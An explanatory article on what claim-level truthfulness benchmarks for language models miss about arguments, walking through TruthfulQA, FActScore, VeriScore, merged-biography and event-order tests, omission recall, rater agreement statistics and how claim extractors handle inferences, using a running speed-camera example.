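# What truthfulness benchmarks miss about arguments, and how arguments can be scored

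## What do truthfulness benchmarks measure, and what is an argument?

A truthfulness benchmark is a standard test of how often a language model (a program that generates text, such as ChatGPT or Claude) states what is true. Researchers use these tests to compare models, and AI companies publish the results when they release a new model. Most are claim-level benchmarks, which score whether the model's separate statements, or its one final answer, are true, but not whether the statements support each other.

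People often want arguments from a language model, though. In logic, an argument is a set of premises that someone offers in support of a conclusion, and the premises can all be true even when the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a town installs 40 speed cameras in January 2025, and its crashes fall by 25%, from 200 in 2024 to 150 in 2025. A resident asks a model whether the cameras worked, and the model gives these figures and concludes that the cameras prevented crashes. It does not mention that crashes also fell by 25% in the neighbouring towns, which had no cameras. The figures in the answer are all correct, but they are poor evidence that the cameras prevented crashes.

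Claim-level benchmarks come in two designs. In a fixed-question test, the model answers questions whose answers the designers already know. In a claim-splitting test, the model writes at length and a checker then splits the text into claims.

### Fixed questions with known answers

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known set of fixed questions, is now mostly of historical interest. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics, written to draw out falsehoods that people often repeat. For instance, GPT-3 answered a question about the effects of cracking one's knuckles with a warning about arthritis. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. One explanation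 Lin and colleagues offered is that larger models imitate their training text more closely, including its misconceptions.

Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. By this definition, "No comment" is truthful, and so is a true statement unrelated to the question. To catch such answers, they also scored informativeness. When answers had to meet both criteria, the best model's score fell to 21% and the person's to 87%. Neither criterion covers the reasons an answer gives.

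Many people ran TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test with one correct answer and four or five wrong ones. Several of the wrong answers were paraphrases of each other, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's creators replaced this format with a choice between one true and one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, which suggests that they had not been exploiting the flaw much. The creators also stressed that the benchmark covers only a narrow aspect of truthfulness, and reported that the strongest model they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance.

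The repair did not remove every shortcut, and a good score on this test can still come partly from style. *Judging by the Cover*, from September 2026, describes a simple classifier that uses six surface features of an answer, such as its length, its hedging and whether it opens with a negation. Without access to the question, it picks out true answers 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

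### Splitting a text into claims

Fixed questions also reveal only what their designers thought to ask, which *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) calls availability bias. The claim-splitting design avoids this bias. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which checks biographies against Wikipedia, set the pattern for most later work. Its procedure has four steps.

1. Ask the model for a text, in their case a short biography of a named person, and set aside any refusals.
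2. Break the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information.
3. Look up each claim in the chosen source and label it supported or not supported.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

The result is the text's factual precision:

factual precision = S / T

where S is the number of atomic claims that the source supports and T is the total number of atomic claims. A model's FActScore is the average of this fraction over all the texts it agreed to write.

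The speed-camera answer states four facts: the town installed 40 cameras, it installed them in January 2025, it had 200 crashes in 2024, and it had 150 in 2025. The town's records support all four, so the answer scores 4/4, or 100%, on these facts. If the checker also extracts "the cameras prevented crashes" as a fifth claim and rejects it, the score drops to 4/5, or 80%. The answer would get the same score if the checker accepted its conclusion but found that it named the wrong month.

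That last result follows from one of three assumptions that Min and colleagues state: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because these meet the conditions fairly well, and they warn against using the method on nuanced or debatable material. Averaging also assumes that true claims always add up to a true text. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) spells out this assumption and refutes it.

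In the original study, human annotators checked biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-assisted PerplexityAI 71.5%. The work cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version in which one language model splits the text into claims and another checks each claim against retrieved passages. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores, but an average can be close even when individual judgments are wrong, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out. ChatGPT was the better checker of individual claims, but its overall scores were further off for two of the three models because it mostly erred by accepting claims it should have rejected.

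Precision also doesn't measure what a text leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Min and colleagues include a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how she regained her place in the succession.

Two successors tried to take the method beyond biographies. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) explain in *VERISCORE* that SAFE extracts claims, rewrites them to replace vague references such as "he" with names, and then discards those that are not relevant enough to check. They found that it splits claims too finely. For example, it drew these separate claims from a passage about Longwood House: the house is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best such museums, and it is one of the best in the world. Each claim counts toward the score, so one remark can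 count as much as four.

VeriScore, their own method, differs mainly in what it extracts. The extracting model reads each sentence together with its neighbours and takes out only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of a single event or state that a reliable outside source could confirm. It skips opinions, advice and fiction. Each claim then serves as a Google query, and a language model reads up to ten results and decides whether they support every part of the claim. The final score combines precision with a rough measure of coverage:

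P = S / T  
R = min(S / K, 1)  
F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here K is the typical number of claims for that kind of question, which Song and colleagues set at the median across all the models' responses. If K were 10, the five-claim version of the speed-camera answer would have P = 0.8 and R = 0.4, giving an F1 of about 0.53. Adding four more supported facts of any kind would raise R to 0.8, and a fact about the colour of the cameras would count as much as one about crashes in neighbouring towns.

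Most claims that VeriScore marks "unsupported" are unconfirmed rather than shown to be false. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, 55% were supported, under 3% were contradicted, and the other 42% were inconclusive, usually because no result confirmed some part of the claim or the link between its parts. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore groups them with the inconclusive claims.

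Later tools use the same basic method. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the original, *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VeriScore, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5. An audit from October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues), shows how much such scores depend on the set-up. It applied VeriScore to a small open model and to five variants of it trained to be more factual. Two changes to the scoring each made more difference than the training did. Removing true claims unrelated to the prompt, which VeriScore had credited, lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every variant that answered at length. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered it by about another 20 points and changed the ranking.

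### What laboratories report in 2026

Laboratories still rely mostly on fixed questions, though harder ones than TruthfulQA's. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical document that accompanied the model, has separate tests for invented facts, invented facts in several languages, and questions with false premises. It also includes MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. To test for invented facts, the company used an internal question set called 100Q-Hard and two public ones, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, all without web search. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of 100Q-Hard correctly and said it was unsure on 12.9%. It got the remaining 27% wrong, for a net score (correct minus incorrect) of about 33.

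OpenAI has reported errors per claim and per response. These rates can differ widely because a long response makes many claims, and any of them can be wrong. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports that 0.8% of claims by GPT-5.2, an older model, were false, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

AA-Omniscience is the easiest of these to follow over time, because an outside company, Artificial Analysis, runs it on everyone's models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists it under factuality and truthfulness. Jackson, Keating and colleagues built it from 6,000 questions on 42 topics (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Scores range from -100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged, so a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores zero.

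Scores have risen fast. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The newer version drops questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the old one, so the improvement is, if anything, larger than the rise in scores.

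A single index can obscure how often a model answers wrongly and how often it declines. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or half-answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. That rate and its net score of 54 imply that it got roughly 59% right and only 5% wrong. Gemini leads on net score because it declines more often, even though it gives fewer right answers.

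Models have more room to improve on open-ended tests. In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski asked 20 models to state everything they knew about randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects. None of the leaders just named were among them. GPT-5 Nano reached 92.8% precision, but its statements covered only 8.9% of the facts in the reference collection. No model covered more than 35%.

All these figures measure what models know and when they decline to answer. None of the scores depends on whether a model's conclusion follows from the facts, so a model could top every table and still draw the wrong conclusion from the speed camera example.

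### The parts of an argument

Logic has names for that move and for the ways in which it can succeed or fail.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | A statement that someone offers as a reason | "All the town's buses run on diesel." |
| Conclusion | The statement that the premises are supposed to support | "So the number 7 bus runs on diesel." |
| Inferential step | The move from given premises to a conclusion, as distinct from the truth of either | Going from "all the town's buses" to "the number 7 bus" |
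| Logical validity | The conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true | "All metals float; iron is a metal; so iron floats." (Valid, with a false premise) |
| Soundness | The argument is valid and its premises are true | "All metals conduct electricity; iron is a metal; so iron conducts electricity." |
| Argument strength | How much the premises raise the probability of the conclusion when they do not guarantee it | "The bus was on time on 95 of the last 100 days, so it will be on time tomorrow." (Strong, but not valid) |
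| Fallacy | A recognised pattern that appears to support its conclusion but does not, or does so too weakly | "Nobody has proved the additive harmful, so it is safe." |

The speed-camera answer has true premises but is invalid, meaning its conclusion could still be false. Better weather or less traffic, for example, can reduce crashes after a town installs cameras. Invalidity alone is not a serious flaw, because hardly any argument about cause and effect is strictly valid, whether in road safety, medicine or economics, and a test that failed every invalid argument would fail most of science. For arguments like this one, it is more useful to measure strength, which is how well the premises support the conclusion.

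Probability theory gives one way to put a number on it. Write H for the hypothesis that the cameras prevented crashes and E for the evidence that crashes fell by a quarter. Bayes' rule then states:

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The fraction at the end, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly E favours H. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fall this large had a 50% chance of happening if the cameras worked and a 5% chance if they did not. The ratio is 10, so someone who began with even odds should end at ten to one in favour of the cameras. But crashes fell just as much in neighbouring towns without cameras, so a fall this large was evidently quite likely even if the cameras did not work, say 50%. The ratio drops to 1, and the town's own figures are no longer evidence that the cameras worked.

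No additional premise can make a valid argument invalid. If all the town's buses run on diesel, then so does the number 7, whatever else one learns. A strong argument, however, can become weak when one more fact is added, so a grader judging strength has to consider the relevant facts the writer left out as well as the stated premises. A list of the writer's own claims does not contain those facts.

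The model's answer also fits a fallacy with an old Latin name, *post hoc ergo propter hoc*: one thing came after another, so the first caused the second. Calling it a fallacy does not show that the conclusion is false. The neighbouring towns may have lowered their speed limits that year, in which case the cameras could have prevented crashes after all. What fails is the inferential step, and a grader can mark that down without knowing what the cameras really did. (Whether strength is all there is to a good argument is itself a matter of dispute among theorists.)

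### Judge models and agreement between raters

Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a judge model, a language model that grades the output of other models. Lin and colleagues built an early one for TruthfulQA by training a small version of GPT-3 on about 22,000 labelled answers. On answers from models not represented in its training data, it matched the human verdict of true or false 90 to 96% of the time.

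Newer judges usually follow written instructions and have no special training. The choice of judge also matters. When Amatya and colleagues had a second judge regrade their TruthfulQA answers, up to a third of the labels changed. Giordano and Razniewski compared seven judges and chose Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, partly because it was cheap and partly because it agreed with human labels in 80% of cases.

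Whether 80% is good depends on how often raters would agree by luck. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The commonest one for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Suppose two raters read the same 100 arguments, each call 80 of them sound, and agree on 80. If they had assigned these labels at random, both would say "sound" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both "unsound" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

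The counts help explain the low kappa. The raters must have agreed on 70 sound arguments and 10 unsound ones, and each must have rejected 10 that the other accepted. Of the 30 arguments that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only 10. The raw 80% agreement doesn't show how little they agreed on which arguments were unsound, which is what matters to anyone trying to find bad arguments. If each rater had called half of the arguments sound, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

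In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, two of the authors independently labelled 300 extracted claims and agreed on 78%, for a kappa of 0.50. Raw agreement was lower than in the invented example, but kappa was higher because the verdicts were more evenly spread. Song and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for three or more raters, and got 0.73 when three people checked the same 50 claims against search results. By a common rule of thumb, values above about 0.6 are "substantial". Both studies concern single factual claims, which should be easier to judge than arguments.

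Krippendorff's alpha, the other coefficient in wide use, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5, which is useful when raters score quality on a numerical scale instead of answering yes or no. For the 100 arguments above, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Neither coefficient can detect an error that the raters share. If both raters had accepted the speed-camera argument because neither knew about the neighbouring towns, the calculation would have counted that as agreement.

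## How can a text made of true claims mislead?

A text can mislead even when each of its claims is true. The writer may merge true claims about different people into one story, tell true events in an order that suggests the wrong cause, or leave out a fact that would change the reader's mind. Claim-level scoring would still rate such a text as accurate, because it checks each claim separately.

### Facts about two people in one biography

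Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, once wrote a biography of Dick Hanley in which he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, so the biography has a FActScore of 100% even though the man it describes never existed.

Chiang and Lee showed in 2024 that models of the time often made this mistake. They picked 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the people who share a name (4.6 people per name on average). For each name, they gave a model five Wikipedia passages and asked it to write a biography based only on them.

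They also changed the scoring. Their version, D-FActScore, groups the claims before checking them. Two claims belong to the same group if a reader with no other knowledge would take them to be about the same person. The checker then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks all the group's claims against that page alone. The score is still the share of claims that are supported. The Hanley biography forms a single group, so either the birth or the death now counts as an error. A biography of the historian John Hemming gave him one namesake's school and another's physics degree, and its score dropped from 100% to 71%.

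Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models in both ways.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count, per text | People the facts came from, per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Tulu and Llama, which mixed people up most, scored about 9 and 16 percentage points lower on D-FActScore than on FActScore. Llama ranked above Tulu on FActScore but below it on D-FActScore. Llama copied more sentences straight from the passages, which raised its FActScore, while Tulu was better at telling the people apart. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models as the annotators did, but it gave Llama 86.4%, 8 points more than the annotators gave it.

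All three models are long out of date, and even then ChatGPT usually wrote separate biographies for separate people. But the flaw in the scoring doesn't depend on the model, because any method that checks each claim alone, against everything Wikipedia has on the name, will give full marks to a merged biography.

### True events in the wrong order

A text can also mislead through the order in which it presents events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a woman called Amy, whose partner Mike is violent towards her. They break up, and she later goes out with John. The misleading version contains the same events but puts the outing with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

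Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark of such stories, MontageLie, from 1,303 TV transcripts and literary texts, each with an accurate summary. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turned every summary into four lies of increasing subtlety:

1. It broke the summary into a list of separate events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffled the list by a set amount.
3. The model wrote a new story from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time as the next thing that happened.

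The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs that end up in the wrong order:

shuffle degree = I / (n(n − 1) / 2)

where I is the number of reversed pairs and n is the number of events. Five events make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives a shuffle degree of 0.1. The easiest lies have a degree of 0.8 to 0.9, which is close to a full reversal, and the hardest 0.05 to 0.15. Two annotators checked the lies made from 50 of the summaries. At every level of difficulty, they found that at least 96% of the lies changed the meaning and at least 98% kept the events themselves intact.

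The benchmark uses AUC-ROC, the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen accurate summary higher than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FActScore, using GPT-4o mini, got 50.5%. It looks up each event separately and finds it in the source, so the lies do as well as the accurate summaries. GPT-4o mini reached 64.2% when it read the whole summary alongside the source and gave a single score. That was the best result of any existing method, though it got only 58.6% on the hardest lies.

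The judges in this test were GPT-4o mini and open models of up to 70 billion parameters, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so 64% is a poor guide to what a current judge could do. A stronger model would help FActScore much less, because FActScore doesn't check the order of events.

Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, adds order to claim-by-claim checking. It separates events from descriptions (such as "octopuses have three hearts") and checks both against the source. It then lists the supported events twice, once in the order of the source and once in the order of the summary, and measures how far the two lists differ:

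DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

Here E is the share of events that the source supports, D is the share of descriptions it supports, O is 1 minus the shuffle degree, and α is the fraction of claims that are events. A summary with eight events and two descriptions, all true, and a shuffle degree of 0.35 has a DoveScore of 0.8 × 1 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.72 and a FActScore of 1.

DoveScore reached 65.3% on MontageLie, 15 points above FActScore with the same model but only one point above asking that model to judge the whole text. On the hardest lies it got 57.9%, slightly less than the best whole-text judge. Those lies reverse so few pairs that the penalty is small, and a few sorting mistakes could easily hide it. The formula also gives every reversed pair the same penalty. Swapping two unrelated scenes lowers the score as much as swapping Mike's violence and Amy's outing, although only the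 second swap changes who seems to be to blame.

### Misleading narration and bad argument

D-FActScore and DoveScore both show that the relations between claims matter, but neither tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The Hanley biography has no conclusion to test. A MontageLie story may suggest a cause, but DoveScore only compares the order of its events with the order in the source.

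The speed-camera answer would score 100% on both D-FActScore and DoveScore, because its four facts all concern the same town and correctly place the fall in crashes after the installation of the cameras. The right order is even part of the problem, since *post hoc* reasoning starts from the fact that one event followed another.

Chiang and Lee acknowledge this gap with an example. Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan, and Tokyo has about 14 million people. Joining these facts with "because" produces a nonsensical sentence, though both halves are true. Chiang and Lee did not test for such false links and left them to later work.

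### Facts that a text leaves out

The speed-camera answer leaves out the fact that crashes fell just as much in the neighbouring towns. Factual precision counts only the claims a text makes, so the omission doesn't lower the answer's score. Adding the fact would change the score from 4/4 to 5/5, which is still 100%, even though the fact removes the reason to believe the conclusion.

To measure omissions, a grader needs a list of the facts that a good answer would contain. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, compile this list automatically. They retrieve documents about the question, extract facts from them, and have a judge model rate each fact from 1 to 5 on two scales: its relevance to the question and its salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them into a single importance score. The results are a plain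 and a weighted recall:

recall = facts covered / facts on the list

weighted recall = total importance of the facts covered / total importance of the facts on the list

Suppose the list for the speed-camera question contains the answer's four facts and the omitted one about the neighbouring towns. Plain recall is 4/5, or 80%. Suppose the judge gives the four facts top marks for both relevance and salience, but gives the fifth top marks for relevance and the lowest mark for salience because it concerns other towns. If importance is the average of the two ratings, the fifth fact has an importance of 0.5, and weighted recall is 4 / 4.5, or 89%. With these invented ratings, the weighting makes the omission look less serious.

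A different judge might rate the fact about the neighbouring towns higher, but an importance score would still measure only how much the fact matters by itself. This fact matters because it changes what the other facts imply, and a recall score of 80% or 89% doesn't reflect that effect.

The list's reliability also depends on the documents behind it. Jafari and colleagues tested six small or older models, and for biographies no model had more than about 14% of its claims supported. The checker counted a claim as supported only if the retrieved passages confirmed it, so these figures depend heavily on the retrieval as well as on the models' factual accuracy.

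More human work went into the list for GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to draft 1,813 questions with a rubric for each, and human annotators then revised them. The questions are ones a person wearing smart glasses might ask about something in view, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it.

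Chen and colleagues object that earlier measures of precision and recall treat an answer as a set of independent facts. If a question asks which dishes use an ingredient, a good answer has to name enough dishes, but it doesn't have to include any particular one. An account of how something developed has to give the stages in order. Their rubrics can therefore include lists that need every item, lists that need only some, ordered processes, and relationships between things. Fixed rules convert each rubric into about 15 short checks, such as whether the answer names at least two of seven dishes. Almost all the questions (98%) need something beyond single facts, but only 6% involve an explicit relationship, the type closest to an inferential step.

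A judge model decides whether the answer meets each check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. The score for a group of checks is:

score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

where M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks met, partly met, missed and contradicted. An answer that meets seven of ten checks and misses three scores 0.70. If it contradicts one of those three instead of missing it, the score is (7 − 2) / (7 + 2 + 2), or 0.45, so a false statement costs more than silence. The final score gives a weight of 60% to essential content, 30% to valuable additions and 10% to background.

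Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 58.7%. It missed 29% of the checks and contradicted only 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 missed more, 39%, but contradicted fewer, under 3%. Part of the shortfall came from failing to recognise the object in the photograph. When the question named the object, Gemini's score rose to 73.7%. Both models now have successors, but their results show a gap in precision scores, which would have penalised Gemini's contradictions and ignored the 29% of checks it missed.

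Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 regrade all the answers, and it ranked the 14 models in the same order as Gemini had. Gemini therefore probably didn't win by favouring its own answers as a judge. But Gemini also drafted the rubrics, and the regrading doesn't show whether they favour the facts that Gemini tends to mention.

A rubric in this style could handle the speed-camera question well if its author added an essential check that the answer compares the town with similar towns. But the author has to know that the comparison matters, and someone has to work out the right checks for every question.

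An answer to a disputed question can also leave out a whole side. *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,941 debatable questions, such as whether birth order influences personality. Each question has several partial answers, each arguing for one view and drawing on documents from sources such as government and university websites. GPT-4 drafted the partial answers, and three annotators removed the poor ones.

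Xu and colleagues score answers on dispute awareness and perspective diversity. For dispute awareness, a judge model decides whether an answer acknowledges the disagreement. For perspective diversity, they use perplexity to measure how easily a small language model can predict the partial answers when given the tested model's answer. At a perplexity of 3, predicting the next word is about as hard as choosing among three equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, because an answer that already contains a view makes the partial answer arguing for that view easier to predict. In a test on 500 answers, rankings by this measure correlated well with human rankings (0.825, where 1 means the same order).

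The 12 models tested date from 2023 and 2024. Depending on the model, between 72% and 95% of answers acknowledged the dispute. Coverage varied more, and models that wrote longer answers tended to cover more. The four models with the best coverage wrote about 400 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, and the model with the worst coverage wrote 72. Five of the models were also tested with a prompt that asked for comprehensive answers, and all five improved.

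An answer can cover every view without weighing the evidence. Xu and colleagues warn that an answer could score well by listing many views on climate change, yet leave the reader thinking they are all equally sound. In the speed-camera case, an answer could get credit for dispute awareness by reporting that people disagree about cameras, even if it didn't mention the neighbouring towns.

### True statements that mislead a reader

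Models are used to grade arguments as well as write them. A model that grades an argument has to notice when a true statement is irrelevant to the question, and several tests suggest that models are not very good at this.

*TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in Farsi and English, each with a hint that is true but irrelevant. One question asks which country the first wife of the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh came from. The answer is Switzerland. The hint is that he married a German student in 1931, which is true, but she was his second wife.

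Without hints, nine models answered about 48% of the questions correctly. With hints, accuracy fell to 23% in English and 25% in Farsi, and the share of answers matching the hint rose from about 22% to about 66%. When the models got a relevant explanation instead, they were right 97% of the time. The prompt introduced each hint as "a piece of information" and let the models reply only with an option number, so a model that didn't know the answer had some reason to assume the hint was relevant.

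A newer study, *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), avoids much of that problem by counting only questions that a model gets right without help. It tested six open models on 959 questions, each paired with a true statement about the wrong year, place or person. For example, a question about California's minimum wage in 2015 might come with the figure for 2016. The true statement made the models switch to the matching wrong answer in 29% of cases, compared with 75% for a false statement that supported the same wrong answer.

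The 29% average combines very different results. OLMo 2 13B switched 73% of the time, while the other five models averaged 21%. Confusion between people or things with the same name was by far the worst kind, with 74% of answers switching. This is the Dick Hanley problem from the reader's side. When asked separately, the models identified only 62% of the true statements as not applying to the question. Even when they did, they still chose the wrong answer 20% of the time. The models were fairly small, and Wang and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in those that had it, so stronger models may well do better.

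When Wang and colleagues added the correct fact, the true but irrelevant statement misled the models in under 1% of cases, while the false statement still misled them in 21%. A reader who has both true facts can usually see which one applies, which suggests that a grader would also catch many misleading omissions if given the missing fact.

Real messages mislead in more varied ways than these test questions do. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, analysed 2,216 public messages that professional fact-checkers had investigated, mostly statements by politicians and posts on social media. Yi calls a message misleading when the interpretation it encourages differs from the one the evidence supports, whether or not its individual statements are true. One post gave accurate figures for changes in US poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden. It implied that Trump's policies deserved credit and Biden's deserved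 blame, but left out the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that affected the figures.

Yi assigned a main mechanism to 2,052 of the messages. The most common, at 24.8%, was unsupported inference, where a message encourages a conclusion that the evidence doesn't justify. Exaggeration accounted for 22.8%, omission for 17.6%, and fabrication for about 16%. These shares show that checking individual facts would miss much of what misleads people, though they don't describe public debate in general, because fact-checkers choose suspicious claims to investigate.

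Yi then gave five models each message with a short description of its context, but without the fact-checkers' evidence. The models were good at inferring what a reader would take from the message. Claude Fable 5's inference matched the reference in 97% of cases, and the weakest model's in 84%. They were much worse at naming the mechanism. Claude Fable 5's F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 0.52. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 0.38, even though it had helped prepare the reference labels when it had the evidence. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.58 on unsupported inference and 0.46 on omission. Without the evidence, a model can often detect that a conclusion goes too far, but it can rarely identify what the writer left out.

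## Can a fact-checker treat an inference as one more claim?

A defender of claim-level scoring has a good reply to the speed-camera example. "These crash figures show that the cameras worked" is itself a claim that can be true or false. If a benchmark misses the bad inference, that is because the extractor left this claim off the list, and a more thorough extractor would include it.

Splitting a claim into parts can expose an unsupported causal claim. *CREDENCE* (2026), a method for splitting claims, includes an example about APOE4, a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. The claim is that APOE4 raises two markers of the disease in neurons and causes some of the neurons to degenerate. The evidence supports the parts about the markers but not the part about degeneration. A checker accepted the claim when it read it whole, but rejected the part about degeneration when the claim was split into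 three.

The checker rejected a causal claim there, comparable to "the cameras prevented crashes". The defender needs a different claim, that the crash figures are good evidence that the cameras prevented crashes. The cameras may well have worked even though these figures are poor evidence of it, so an extractor that lists only the causal claim has not listed the inference.

### What extractors do with "because" and "therefore"

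Some extractors remove inferences on purpose. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, an extractor that first discards whatever a fact-checker could not verify. Its prompt gives "This implies that John Smith is a courageous person" as an example of a sentence with nothing to verify, and it treats closing summaries the same way. Another example begins with "Therefore" and draws a general lesson for new businesses from one woman's experience at a networking club. The prompt keeps her experience and cuts the lesson. Claimify would probably also discard "These figures show that the cameras worked."

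The test that Claimify passed rewards this behaviour, since an extractor that kept inferences would have lost marks. Three annotators marked which of 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim, and their guidelines also classed "This implies that..." as mere interpretation. Claimify matched their labels on 91.8% of the sentences in the final sample.

Song and colleagues' VeriScore prompt excludes hypotheticals, including anything phrased with "would be". That rules out "without the cameras, there would have been 200 crashes", which is roughly what "the cameras prevented 50 crashes" means.

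Other methods keep the causal words. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts the model to look for relationships within a sentence before splitting it. The relationships listed in the prompt include causes ("X happened because Y"), time order, comparison and attribution, but not evidence for a conclusion.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, give causes a place in the score. Their method represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches details such as time, place or cause as separate qualifiers. The core fact counts as one unit and so does each qualifier. "Crashes fell by 25% because the town installed cameras" would become:

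(crashes, fell by, 25%), with the qualifier (cause: the town installed cameras)

If the checker accepts the fall but rejects the cause, the sentence scores 1/2. A method that kept the sentence as one claim would score it 0, and a method that dropped the "because" clause would score it 1.

But "because" has two uses. In "crashes fell because the town installed cameras", it introduces a cause. In "the cameras worked, because crashes fell", it introduces a reason to believe the cameras worked, since the fall in crashes did not make them work. None of the ten worked examples in the TriQua prompt contains the second use. The prompt also has a rule for reported claims that would hide many inferences. Under this rule, the main fact in "the council concluded from the figures that the cameras worked" is that the council concluded this, which a checker could confirm from the minutes of a meeting.

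### How much context a claim keeps

One practical reason to leave inferences out when extracting claims is that each claim has to make sense alone. The definition of an atomic claim in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires that a checker be able to assess the claim without the text before or after it. A sentence that starts with "therefore" fails that test unless the extractor copies the premises into it.

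How much to copy is a problem even for simple facts. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss the claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. In its original context the claim is about a Swedish footballer, and it is false. Without that context, a page about someone else of the same name could confirm it. Adding the footballer's date of birth and club would settle who she is, but then a page would have to confirm those details as well. Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose two criteria for what they call a molecular fact:

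- **Decontextuality:** the rewritten claim, read alone, means what the original meant in context.
- **Minimality:** among the rewrites that meet the first criterion, choose the one that the largest number of documents fully support.

They tested this on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's collection of biographies of people who share names. A judgment counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on evidence about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for bare atomic claims and 74.7% for molecular ones. A simpler prompt that added context more freely reached 76.2%. However, people who examined 25 of the claims found needless detail in 56% of its rewrites and 24% of the molecular ones.

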